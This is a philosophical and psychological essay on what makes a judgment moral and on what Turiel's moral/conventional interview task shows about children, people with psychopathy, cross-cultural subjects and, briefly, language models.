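# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Moral Judgment, and What Competence Tests Can Show

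## What it means to ask whether a judgment is moral

A moral judgment is a judgment that something is morally right or wrong, as opposed to imprudent, illegal, unconventional or ugly. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what sets such judgments apart, and psychologists have built tests to detect them in children and in people with psychopathy or brain damage. The same question now arises for language models. The sentence "Hitting him was wrong" shows the difficulty. A four-year-old might say it and mean only that teachers scold children who hit. A man with a diagnosis of psychopathy might say it because he knows what other people call wrong. A language model might produce it because similar sentences usually follow descriptions of hitting in its training text. Or any of them might be judging that the hitting was morally wrong. Since the words are the same in each case, the difference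 must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the speaker understands by "wrong", what the speaker feels or is moved to do, or the reasons behind the sentence.

### Moral as opposed to what

The word "moral" has two opposites. Frankena (1973) pointed out in *Ethics* that people sometimes use it to mean morally right or good, and then its opposite is "immoral". They also speak of moral problems, moral codes and moral arguments, where the word means "pertaining to morality" and its opposite is "non-moral". A slaveholder who sincerely thinks it wrong to help a runaway makes a moral judgment in the second sense, even though the judgment is immoral. The question about the child, the man and the model is whether their judgments are moral in this second sense, not whether they are correct.

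Researchers sometimes confuse whether a judgment is moral with whether it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, psychologists who offer evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional sometimes then write as if they had shown it to be true. Someone could just as easily make the opposite mistake, finding that a language model's answers score highly against the correct ones and reporting that the model makes moral judgments.

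The non-moral alternatives are fairly clear in central cases. Frankena contrasted morality with prudence, which is based on a person's own desires and interests; with law, which officials can change by a deliberate act and enforce by physical force; and with convention, which rests largely on appearance, taste and convenience. The same "ought" can belong to any of them. If I say you ought to do something because it will help you in business, the advice is prudential. If the reason is that it will produce a striking contrast of colours, the advice is aesthetic, and if the reason is that you promised, it is moral. People are much less sure about borderline cases. In *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, Stich (2019) asks whether the unspoken rules for queuing at a coffee shop, or rules for dressing at funerals, are moral rules or mere etiquette.

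It also matters whether the question concerns one judgment or the general capacity to make them. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whom Stich discusses, describes the moral sense as "a faculty for making moral judgments" and argues that nobody can explain how the faculty evolved without first saying what a moral judgment is. A person who has the capacity can say "hitting him was wrong" without exercising it, by reading the words aloud or quoting a school rule, so one such utterance doesn't show that the capacity is missing. Something necessary for acquiring the capacity may also be unnecessary for a particular judgment. Perhaps nobody could learn to make moral judgments without ever having felt distress at another person's pain, although an adult who has learned can judge an act wrong while feeling nothing.

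Moral judgment differs from moral knowledge, moral agency and moral responsibility. To count as moral knowledge, a judgment must at least be true and have good grounds. *The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a usage in which a moral agent is someone who meets certain conditions of intellect and will, almost always including rationality. A creature that could recognize wrongdoing but could not control its own conduct might therefore judge without being an agent. Moral responsibility concerns whether others may properly praise or blame someone. Frankena classed "What he did was wrong" separately from "He is responsible for what he did" because the first evaluates an act and the second a person. A court that holds a man with psychopathy responsible for an assault has not thereby found that he makes moral judgments. Inferring responsibility from moral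 judgment, or the reverse, requires a further argument.

### Conditions and tests

A condition is necessary for moral judgment if there is no moral judgment without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees moral judgment. A test is diagnostic if its result makes it substantially more or less probable that the subject has the capacity being tested, even if the result is not proof.

Pregnancy illustrates the difference between necessary, sufficient and diagnostic conditions. Being alive is necessary for being pregnant, and carrying twins is sufficient. A home test is diagnostic. Its strip changes colour when the urine contains enough of a hormone that the body makes in quantity during pregnancy. Being alive would be worthless as a test because everyone who might take the test is alive. The hormone does not constitute pregnancy, since some tumours produce it, and in the first days after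 conception there is too little of it to detect. The strip works because the hormone and pregnancy usually occur together in the people who use it.

To judge that an act of hitting was wrong, a speaker presumably has to understand that one person struck another. But a child who thinks of hitting merely as something teachers punish understands this too, so testing for that understanding won't distinguish this child from one who judges that hitting is wrong. Suppose that in one school the children who make moral judgments are, with few exceptions, the ones who can explain what a promise is. Asking children there to explain promises would be a good test of moral judgment, although knowing about promises is no part of judging that hitting is wrong. The same test could be useless for a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of definitions of promising. How strongly a pass indicates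 moral judgment depends on how likely a subject without that capacity would be to pass.

Critics therefore do not refute a test by showing that it measures something other than moral judgment itself, and its defenders cannot infer from its success what moral judgment consists in.

### The conditions that philosophers proposed

The modern search for a definition of moral judgment began with R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* in 1952. In 1957 Alasdair MacIntyre wrote, with some exaggeration, that listing the distinctive features of moral utterances was the central task of contemporary moral philosophers. Most of the features these philosophers proposed were formal, meaning that they didn't limit what a moral judgment could be about.

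Hare's best-known proposal was that moral judgments are universalizable. As Price (2018) summarizes it in *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)*, moral statements invoke universal principles that apply to all similar cases. Hare gave this idea a strict linguistic form, which Stich explains as the requirement that a moral rule contain only predicates, with no names or definite descriptions (phrases that pick out one individual, such as "the mayor of Leeds"). The predicates can be as narrow as one likes, so a rule for people with four left-handed grandparents qualifies if it covers all such people, wherever and whenever they live. On this account, a speaker who says that hitting him was wrong, but who would not mind the same blow landing on someone else in exactly similar circumstances, is not making a moral judgment.

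MacIntyre replied with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, about a pupil who had to choose between escaping to England and staying with his mother. MacIntyre argued that no objective criterion settles the choice, and that the pupil can conclude that he ought to stay without implying that anyone else in his position ought to. Pathak (2014), in *A Critique of MacIntyrean Morality From a Kantian Perspective*, answers that people in such dilemmas can find a more general maxim, such as that one should always save a life. Even if they can, this shows only that the pupil could judge on a universal principle, whereas Hare holds that he must do so for his judgment to be moral.

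Peter Winch made a related objection in 1965, using Captain Vere, who in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd* condemns a sailor he considers innocent. Winch concluded that he could not have condemned the sailor in the same situation, but he did not accept that either he or Vere must therefore be mistaken. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* holds that nobody has successfully refuted the argument. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) disagrees, arguing that Winch's examples show only that people face dilemmas when moral theory fails to supply an answer. Who is right about Vere's verdict hardly matters for a definition. If Vere can judge that he ought to condemn the sailor without claiming anything about what Winch ought to do, that looks like a moral judgment, whether or not it is correct. T. L. S. Sprigge also attacked universalizability, with a quite different argument.

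Even if every moral judgment is universalizable, so are many other judgments. Frankena observed that a person may be willing to universalize from a prudential point of view. Someone who thinks everybody should save for their own old age has a general rule, but it need not be a moral one. So universalizability might be necessary for a judgment to be moral, but it is not sufficient.

Hare also held that moral judgments are prescriptive. Someone who accepts "one ought to do X" is committed to accepting the command "let me do X", and therefore to doing X when the occasion comes. MacIntyre denied that all moral judgments are like this, and ordinary experience gives him some support. People say, apparently sincerely, that they ought to visit a sick uncle, and then they don't go. A defender of Hare can reply that they failed to live up to a commitment they really had, or that they did not fully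 mean what they said. But if he gives the second reply whenever someone fails to act, he rules out any possible counterexample to Hare's claim.

Other philosophers, including Paul Taylor, held that moral principles are overriding, meaning that they take precedence over any other kind of principle they conflict with. Frankena found this paradoxical, because aesthetic or prudential judgments would become moral ones whenever someone gave them priority. A collector who lets his family go hungry for the sake of a painting does not thereby hold a moral view about the painting. Being overriding also seems unnecessary for a judgment to be moral, since people can think a small lie is morally wrong and still think it worth telling for a quiet evening.

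Another group of proposals concerned what follows a breach. Neighbours reproach the offender, or in Sprigge's harsher version ostracize him, and the offender may punish himself with guilt or shame. But people also reproach one another for bad manners, and Frankena listed sanctions of praise and blame, rather than force, among the things that morality shares with convention. Guilt seems more promising, but Frankena complained that it is hard to tell which feelings are moral except by seeing which judgments they accompany, so the feelings cannot be used to identify the judgments.

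Alan Gewirth proposed that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that nobody can rightly evade them by appealing to their own desires or an institution's practices. Rules of etiquette pose some difficulty for this proposal, since a guest who does not care about manners is still not excused from them. The idea still had a lasting influence because the psychologist Elliot Turiel built it, together with a version of universalizability, into an interview for young children.

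Some philosophers thought that no purely formal account could be enough. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1950 that the meaning of the word "moral" includes a concern for social harmony, and in 1958 Kurt Baier required moral rules to be "for the good of everyone alike". Frankena required less than Baier. On his view, a person takes the moral point of view only if the reasons for the judgment concern how the thing judged affects the lives of sentient beings, including beings other than the person judging. The earlier version that Stich describes excludes pure egoism, pure aestheticism and, on some readings, Friedrich Nietzsche. It does not exclude "Nazi ethics", which required a German to consider the effects of his actions on fellow Germans.

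Baier's stronger condition would apparently exclude a code that sacrifices outsiders to the group, and this counts against the condition. Such a code is a monstrous morality, and denying that it is a morality at all reintroduces the question of correctness through the definition.

Toulmin's proposal has a different weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the definition of morality discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that content alone cannot distinguish moral judgments from others. Someone might be raised to believe that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. He need not be thinking about social harmony, or about anyone being worse off, so the example is a problem for Frankena too. Later writers have defined morality by its function, as whatever makes cooperation possible among selfish individuals, and they have to explain moralities that don't do this. They can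 answer that a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails to do so. But many things that are obviously not moral judgments also help hold societies together.

Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected the search for necessary conditions. They took "moral" to be a family-resemblance term, whose instances share overlapping features but have no single feature common to all.

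According to Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, hundreds of papers on these questions appeared between 1950 and 1980, some by the leading philosophers of the period, but the contributors did not come to agree on any issue. The debate faded during the 1990s, and he thinks this was probably because the main options had been explored and new arguments were hard to find. *Morality*, a 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, still says that morality has proved difficult to define.

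### Describing the concept or reforming it

Part of the trouble was that the participants did not all have the same aim. Hare wanted to capture the concept behind ordinary usage, so he accepted only linguistic evidence. He counted it against a definition if it classed a judgment as moral when people would not ordinarily call it that. H. L. A. Hart and Gewirth also took the task to be descriptive. Frankena thought that a philosopher could equally well ask what the concept ought to be, and he claimed Richard Brandt and G. H. von Wright as allies. He compared the work to defining "scientific judgment", which may be part of an attempt to rethink science.

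The choice between describing and reforming how people use the word "morality" affects what counts as an argument. In 1957 John Ladd published a study of the Navajo that described a largely egoistic set of rules for conduct. If the Navajo, as Ladd described them, had no morality, then having a moral code is not a human universal. To decide whether they had one, someone describing usage would ask whether English speakers call such a code a morality. A reformer would treat the answer as one consideration among several, and would also ask which way of drawing the line is more useful for moral theory.

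Anyone describing usage also has to say whose usage it is. Stich cites a study in which Levine and colleagues asked American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people to sort a long list of normative judgments into moral and nonmoral ones. The groups' answers differed strikingly. Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese and Western participants class different transgressions as moral. If these groups have different concepts, Stich argues, it is unclear why any one group's concept should settle the philosophical questions. The findings do not quite prove that the concepts differ, since people can share a concept but apply it differently because they disagree about what God commands or who gets hurt. But the findings make it risky for researchers to rely on their own sense of which judgments sound moral.

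Reform avoids this problem but creates another. A psychologist may give "moral judgment" a technical meaning and then find that four-year-olds make moral judgments in that sense. That finding doesn't bear on moral judgment in the ordinary sense until someone supplies an argument connecting the two. In *Morality, Definition of*, Wong sees a similar gap in philosophy, where philosophers argue about the content and force of morality while assuming one definition or another, and the variation among definitions undermines their arguments. Stich finds that cognitive scientists still use "moral judgment" for importantly different things, mostly without noticing. If one laboratory reported that a four-year-old makes moral judgments and another reported that the same child does not, both reports could therefore be accurate.

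## The moral/conventional task and what passing it involves

### Why Turiel built it

The moral/conventional task, as psychologists call Turiel's interview, grew out of his disagreement with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Kohlberg and Piaget both thought that small children understand rules only as something adults impose and enforce. On Kohlberg's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a child between about two and a half and six who calls an act wrong means little more than that people get punished for it. On this account, children distinguish moral rules from rules about manners and dress only later. If Kohlberg was right, a four-year-old who says "hitting him was wrong" is not yet making a moral judgment.

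Piaget's evidence came partly from pairs of stories. In one pair, recounted in Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a boy breaks fifteen cups by accident and another boy breaks one cup while trying to sneak some jam. Children under six typically thought the first boy was naughtier. Piaget concluded that children under about seven treat rules as fixed and think justice is whatever the authorities decide. Later researchers thought he had underestimated young children. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite several studies in which children as young as three considered intentions once experimenters removed other complications from the stories. But even a child who ignores intentions might know that pushing people and wearing pajamas to school break different kinds of rule, and testing this required asking children about the rules themselves.

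According to *Social Domain Theory*, an account of the research that followed, by the early 1970s the long-running studies by Kohlberg's own group had begun to produce results that did not fit his sequence of stages. Some of his colleagues adjusted the descriptions of the stages, but Turiel proposed that children form ideas of morality and convention separately, from an early age. Since children use "wrong" for both, he needed questions that would bring out the difference. He drew on Gewirth's idea that moral obligations are categorical to ask whether an act would still be wrong if it were permitted, and on Hare's universalizability to ask whether it would be wrong in other places and times.

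### How the interview works

An interviewer describes a familiar misdeed to a child, often with a drawing, and then asks a fixed series of questions. Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's main collaborators, worked with Jambon and others on *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind* (2012), which gives the wording they used with preschoolers. They first asked whether it was OK for the child in the picture to do it. They then asked whether it would be OK if the teacher didn't see, if no one had ever told the child it was wrong, if all the teachers got together and said that kids could do it, and if it happened at home or at another school. Finally, they asked whether the child should get in trouble, and if so, whether a little or a lot. Many versions of the interview also ask why the act is wrong.

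Here are the answers that Turiel would expect from a typical four-year-old about two misdeeds.

| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pajamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK or not OK? | Not OK | Not OK |
| What if all the teachers said that kids could do it? | Still not OK | OK then |
| What if it happened at another school? | Still not OK | OK there, if that school allows it |
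| Why is it wrong? | The other child could get hurt | There is a rule about what to wear |

The child says that neither act is OK, but distinguishes them when answering the questions about permission and other schools. Psychologists call these answers criterion judgments. Turiel classes the judgment about pushing as moral because the child thinks pushing is wrong whatever the teachers say and wherever it happens. He classes the judgment about pajamas as conventional because the child thinks permission would make them acceptable and does not extend the rule to other schools. He also sorts the child's reasons into justification categories. Harm, injustice and violated rights go with moral judgments, while custom, social coordination, the word of an authority and the likelihood of punishment go with conventional ones. Turiel predicted that the reasons would match the criterion judgments, but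 he uses the criterion judgments to classify.

Smetana and colleagues score each answer separately, giving 1 for a moral answer and 0 for any other, then average the scores for each question over four misdeeds. The first three answers about pushing would earn 1, 1 and 1, and those about pajamas 1, 0 and 0. A child might also say that pushing would be fine if the teachers allowed it but wrong at every other school, which fits neither of Turiel's descriptions. Readers can't tell from the averages for each question how many children answer like that.

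Real answers can come close to the pattern. *Social Domain Theory* quotes an interview with a four-year-old girl about incidents she had just seen at her preschool. A boy had hit another child too hard, and she thought this would not be all right even if there were no rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." Some children had also been noisy, which she thought would be all right without a rule, "Because there is no rule." She knew of a rule against each act, so her answers differed in whether removing the rule would make the act all right.

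### What children answer

Interviews like hers go back to some of the earliest work with preschoolers. In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) sent pairs of investigators to ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One investigator recorded an incident while the other interviewed a child, aged three to five, who had seen it. Nucci and Turiel counted a child as seeing the act as moral if the child thought it was wrong even without a rule against it. A judge who did not know their hypothesis classified the same incidents from written descriptions and agreed with the children on 43 of 46.

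Nucci and Turiel also recorded who reacted to each incident and reported on 98 incidents from the first four schools. Other children, nearly always the victims, responded to 82.5% of the moral incidents, often with tears or angry commands. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 conventional incidents, mostly by telling the child what to do. Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of incident, so the children probably did not learn the difference from how cross the teacher was, though they could have learned it from whether anybody cried.

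Many interview studies followed over the next ten years, using clear cases of moral violations, such as unprovoked hitting and stealing, and of conventional ones, such as chewing gum in class. By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children answered differently about the two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an overwhelming victory for Turiel over Kohlberg and Piaget.

The results are less consistent when the questions are considered separately. Smetana and colleagues followed 70 middle-class American children for a year, beginning when they were between about two and a half and four. They asked about hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling. At the start, the children averaged .93 for saying these acts were not OK, .87 for saying they would be wrong even if no one had ever said so, and .81 for saying they would be wrong elsewhere. But they averaged only .69 for saying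 the acts would be wrong if all the teachers allowed them, and .63 a year later. So about a third of the answers were that permission would make the acts OK. Children who better understood other people's beliefs and desires were more likely to give that answer six months later.

Those averages leave out the conventional misdeeds, and a child passes the task only by treating moral and conventional misdeeds differently. In *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues (2012) seem to have studied the same 70 children. They found that the children made this distinction on every criterion from the first interview.

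Children may begin to distinguish moral from conventional rules not long before that. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* describes research at the University of Munich with 93 children, who watched puppets hurt someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. At two and a half, the children's judgments of the moral and conventional violations correlated at .78, so a child who objected to one kind generally objected to the other. At three and a half, the correlation was .30. Some of the toddlers may have been in the habit of saying no. But perhaps children do begin with a single idea of a rule, as Kohlberg thought, and outgrow it several years earlier than he believed.

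Researchers have found the same pattern well beyond American preschools. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, doubt much of what psychologists have concluded from the task, but they list successful studies with Chinese preschoolers, Korean children, Ijo children in Nigeria, children and adults in the Virgin Islands, and Amish and Mennonite children. They also list studies in which autistic children gave the usual answers. Those answers alone do not show whether the children were judging the act or reacting to a victim's distress. Psychologists later tested the second possibility with a story about a cry baby. The main exception on the list is people with psychopathy, whom James Blair tested in prison.

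Not every study of four-year-olds finds the pattern. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed American four-year-olds videos of moral misdeeds, such as hitting and pushing, and conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas to school. The children rated the moral misdeeds as worse. The researchers then asked 30 of them whether each act would be okay if the teacher said it was. The children still answered "not okay" 70% of the time for the moral misdeeds and 64% of the time for the conventional ones, but the difference was not reliable. An earlier experiment by Yucel had the same result.

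The procedure may explain part of this. Yucel and colleagues asked about permission only when a child had rated the act as bad. A child who saw nothing wrong with wearing pajamas to school was never asked, so the answers came only from children who had judged the act more strictly. The sample was also small, at thirty children. Across the much larger body of earlier research, the distinction is moderate in size and widens with age. So most four-year-olds pass in most studies, but they do not pass every version of the task.

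### How the wording changes the answers

Versions of the task differ a good deal. Many researchers ask how serious the misdeed was. The four-year-olds in Yucel and colleagues' study would pass a test based on seriousness but fail one based on permission. Kelly and Stich note that Smetana does not count severity as a formal criterion. Leaving it out seems right, since taking a classmate's crayon may be a very small moral wrong, while wearing a swimsuit to a funeral only breaks a convention but would shock the mourners.

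Some children may pass the task by judging how serious the misdeeds are. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a 2002 conference paper in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional violations for how serious children thought them. The children did not distinguish the two kinds, either in judging whether the wrongness depended on rules or in the reasons they gave. If that result holds up, children in other studies may partly have been sorting acts into very bad and slightly bad.

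Researchers have argued for longer about whether judgments of punishment should count as a criterion. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, who used versions of the task to compare cultures, asked whether the offender should be stopped or punished. Turiel's collaborators reject that criterion because people punish breaches of both moral and conventional rules. For example, a teacher may keep a child in at break for chewing gum. Smetana and Rote's results give them some support, since only the older preschoolers distinguished the two kinds of misdeed when they rated punishment. Haidt's version also had no question about permission, so an act might count as moral in his study but not in Turiel's.

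"Authority independence" can refer to different questions. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues use the term for the question of whether a misdeed is wrong if the teacher doesn't see it. The children averaged .80 on this question at the start and .92 a year later. But a child who thinks hitting is wrong only because the teacher forbids it could also say it is wrong when the teacher isn't looking, since the rule still applies. Asking whether the teachers could permit hitting comes closer to Gewirth's idea, and the children did worst on that question.

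The word "okay" is ambiguous too. *Question framing effects and the processing of the moral–conventional distinction* (2021) describes an experiment about misdeeds that happened in a distant setting or with an authority's permission. Participants judged either whether the act was okay "for you", giving their own opinion, or whether it was okay "in context", answering as if they lived at the same time as the person in the story. Most participants condemned the moral misdeeds when answering for themselves but not when answering in context. The wording had a similar effect on their answers about conventional misdeeds.

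People who answer the "in context" question may be reporting what others accepted, as a historian can say that duelling was acceptable among officers without approving of it. Under Turiel's scoring rule, their answers would then count as conventional judgments even though they had not said what they themselves thought. A four-year-old who hears "Would it be OK at another school?" has to guess whether the interviewer wants to know what people at that school accept or what the child thinks of it.

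### Classing a judgment and crediting a capacity

Turiel's rule classifies individual judgments, but researchers also use the task to decide whether someone can make moral judgments at all. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, for example, credits preschoolers with an "emerging capacity for genuine moral judgments" based on more than 100 studies. In *Norms with feeling*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols describes a research tradition that explores the capacity for moral judgment through the ability to tell moral from conventional violations.

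The two uses can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answers. Suppose a boy says that wearing pajamas to school would be wrong even if every teacher allowed it, and at every other school too. By Turiel's rule, he is making a moral judgment about pajamas. But as evidence about his capacity, his answers count against him, because he fails to distinguish wearing pajamas from pushing someone. The same difficulty arises with the four-year-olds who told Yucel and colleagues that conventional misdeeds would still not be okay. They may moralize their school's rules, or they may not yet grasp what makes hitting different.

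A person may be able to make moral judgments without being able to distinguish them from conventional ones. Imagine a girl whose parents have convinced her that every broken rule, however trivial, makes somebody suffer. She would treat every rule as a moral one, and so would fail to draw the distinction. But it would be strange to conclude that she cannot judge hitting to be morally wrong.

Inferring the capacity from a single judgment is safer. If the girl at the preschool judged that the hitting was morally wrong, she has the capacity to make moral judgments, because nobody can exercise a capacity they lack. But the conclusion that she has it depends on Turiel's rule having classified her judgment correctly. A more cautious researcher could treat the task as diagnostic, holding that children who consistently separate the two kinds of misdeed probably have the capacity, even if the rule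 misclassifies some of their judgments.

### Nichols's argument against Gibbard

Nichols drew a more ambitious conclusion from children's success. He used it against Allan Gibbard, a sentimentalist, which is to say, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), someone for whom emotions and desires "play a leading role in the anatomy of morality". Gibbard proposed in 1990 that an act is morally wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him for it. On this view, to judge that hitting was wrong is to judge that guilt and resentment are warranted. In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Nichols complains that theories of this sort are far too complex to describe everyday moral judgment. His argument has four premises:

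1. If moral judgments are judgments about when guilt is warranted, nobody can make them without being able to judge when guilt is warranted.
2. Passing the moral/conventional task reflects a basic capacity for moral judgment.
3. Children pass the task by the age of four or earlier.
4. Children do not understand guilt until about seven, and so cannot judge before then when it is warranted.

It follows that four-year-olds make moral judgments without being able to judge when guilt is warranted, and that Gibbard is mistaken.

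Premise 1 is hard to deny if Gibbard's theory describes what anyone who makes a moral judgment is thinking. But his defender can ask how much understanding of guilt that thought requires. Sedgwick's *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* sets out a version of the view on which judging an act wrong means believing that guilt would be fitting, rather than feeling guilt or being disposed to feel it. This helps with adults who judge without feeling anything, but a child with no idea of guilt cannot believe that it is fitting. A comparison with humour helps the defender more. Perhaps calling a clown funny means judging that amusement is a fitting response, and a four-year-old can do that long before she can explain what amusement is. Similarly, she might think that a boy who pushed someone ought to feel bad about it, without having the word "guilt" or a theory of the emotion.

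This also bears on premise 4. Nichols relies on developmental psychologists who say that children come to understand complex emotions such as guilt at about seven, but other psychologists find guilt itself much earlier. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children show guilt over their own misbehaviour by their third birthday, and *The normative turn in early moral development* also reports that they feel guilty at around three when they violate norms. These findings do not contradict Nichols, since a child can feel guilty without understanding guilt. But Gibbard needs something between feeling the emotion and being able to explain it. A three-year-old who feels guilty after pushing someone on purpose, but not after stumbling into him, already has some sense of when guilt is warranted. It would help to know whether young children can do this reliably, and for other people's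 guilt as well as their own.

Premise 3 is well supported for simple cases like hitting and pajamas, despite Yucel and colleagues' results. But the ages of four and seven come from separate lines of research. A better test would give the same children both the task and a measure of how well they understand guilt, as Smetana and colleagues did for understanding of beliefs. Still, three years is a wide gap, and it would be surprising if every four-year-old who passed the task also understood guilt.

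Gibbard's defender has most to gain from attacking premise 2. If passing the task merely tends to accompany moral judgment in adults, it might not do so in four-year-olds, and Nichols needs it to. The girl at the preschool had certainly noticed that hitting hurts whether or not there is a rule against it, but the defender can say that she disliked this and had not yet judged that anyone had done moral wrong. Nichols cannot use Turiel's work to reply, because Turiel took permission and generality from a list of conditions that philosophers disputed, and never argued that the two together were sufficient for moral judgment.

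A defender of Gibbard cannot dismiss the girl's judgment just because she had no thought of guilt, since whether moral judgment requires such a thought is the point in dispute. He would need independent evidence, for example that children begin to use "wrong" differently in other respects once they understand guilt. He also cannot reply that four-year-olds have a basic capacity for moral judgment and that Gibbard was describing the mature one. If the four-year-old's judgment is already a moral judgment, however basic, then Nichols is right that moral judgment does not require judging guilt to be warranted.

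## Whether the task's answer pattern marks out moral judgments

Turiel's rule could misclassify judgments in two ways. The answer pattern would not be sufficient for moral judgment if people said an act would be wrong even with permission and in other places, but didn't judge it morally wrong. It would not be necessary if people judged an act morally wrong, but said it would be acceptable with permission or in another place. Interviews about hitting and pajamas can't reveal much about either possibility, because everyone agrees that hitting is the moral case. Psychologists have therefore asked the same questions about more unusual acts.

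### Disgust, incest and taboo

Nichols expected to find the moral pattern outside morality because he thought emotion produces the pattern. On his theory, children learn rules of every kind from parents and others, and they treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feeling. Hitting causes suffering, which arouses such feeling, so children give the moral answers about hitting. But disgust is a strong feeling too, so people should give similar answers about disgusting breaches of etiquette.

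In an experiment published in 2002, Nichols told participants about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. He asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants answered much as they did about hitting, but their reason was that spitting is disgusting, not that it hurts anyone. In a second experiment, people who were less easily disgusted rated such acts as less serious and were more willing to let the hosts decide. Kelly and Stich add that the answers varied with age. American children and college students both said that these acts were wrong even with permission, but only the children said that they were also wrong in other places.

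Spitting into one's own water seems to be only bad manners. If so, the children's answers show that the pattern isn't sufficient for moral judgment. They also weaken Nichols's own case against Gibbard, which requires that four-year-olds who pass the task are making moral judgments. If disgust can produce the moral answers, a child who passes may only be distinguishing acts that upset her from acts that don't.

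Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron thought that Nichols had overlooked the other guests. In 2009 they repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. 71% of participants said it had affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say that the hosts' permission would not make it OK. The researchers also gave out the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the story, so that reading about Bill could not influence people's answers. With this change, how easily people were disgusted no longer predicted whether they would still condemn the act if, say, it happened in a country that accepted it, but their ratings of harm did.

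The reply is persuasive about many participants. The guests have to watch Bill drink, and the hosts' permission won't make the sight less revolting. Someone who thinks Bill should have considered the guests could be making an ordinary moral judgment, in which case her answers are not evidence against the pattern. But people who had already condemned Bill may have looked for a victim once the experimenters asked about one. 29% of participants did not say that the guests were affected. Nichols's theory would gain some support if those people still refused to let the hosts decide.

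Turiel met a similar difficulty in his own research. In 1991 he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb published interviews with American high school and college students about killing and rape, and also about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many of the students who condemned abortion mentioned harm to the unborn child. But a substantial number of students thought incest was wrong in other countries too, and whatever the law said, yet they typically didn't mention harm, injustice or rights. They said it was abnormal or violated a biological or religious order, or they appealed to custom.

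By Turiel's rule these were moral judgments. Yet he and his colleagues did not call them moral, because they thought it more precise to reserve the word for judgments about prototypical cases. This is awkward because Turiel had written ten years earlier, with Shweder and Nancy Much, that the meaning of "morality" is discovered, not stipulated. If the answers to his questions determine which judgments are moral, he had discovered that moral judgments need not concern harm, injustice or rights. But the answer pattern isn't sufficient for a moral judgment, by his own standard, if he could set the answers aside because the students gave the wrong kind of reason.

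Frank Hindriks and Hanno Sauer have since proposed a third category, "ethical" norms, for rules whose violation disgusts people. They reserve "moral" for norms that people regard as justifiable to everyone. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, objects that this puts the rule against incest outside morality and implies that people are often wrong about what counts as a moral issue. These consequences are a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe the ordinary concept, though someone who wants to reform the concept might accept them.

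Shweder came to doubt Turiel's account after working in India. He and his colleagues compared Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar with Americans living near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Hindus also condemned, as serious moral wrongs, an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the Hindus saw victims in these cases. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that fish was a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit. On this reply, the two groups disagreed about the effects of eating chicken and fish, not about what makes an act morally wrong.

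Haidt therefore wrote stories in which he thought nobody was harmed, and asked participants whether they agreed. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Haidt and his colleagues told the stories to people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. People in Recife were the most likely to treat the acts as moral wrongs, and people in Philadelphia the least. But social class mattered much more than city. In all three cities, poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat the acts as moral wrongs, even when they said no one was harmed.

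These results are hard to compare with Turiel's because Haidt asked about punishment, not permission. His only other test was whether two countries' customs were both OK if people often did the act in one country and never did it in the other. Kelly and Stich reported that the poorer participants' condemnation did not depend on any authority, but Haidt's questions therefore could not show this. Stich lists eight questions in Shweder's interview, including whether the act is a sin and whether it would be wrong if no one knew about it. Shweder and Turiel could therefore both have been right about what they measured.

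Mordecai Nisan's study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel followed Turiel's method more closely. The children gave most of the moral answers about every misdeed Nisan described, including mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. Turiel could still suppose that the children believed someone would suffer from these acts.

In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues presented Mongolian and Chinese participants with acts such as eating a pet dog that had been run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked whether anyone was harmed, as Haidt had, but took their other questions from Turiel. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts that they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia still describes the cross-cultural question as open, because so few studies have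 avoided the earlier problems of method.

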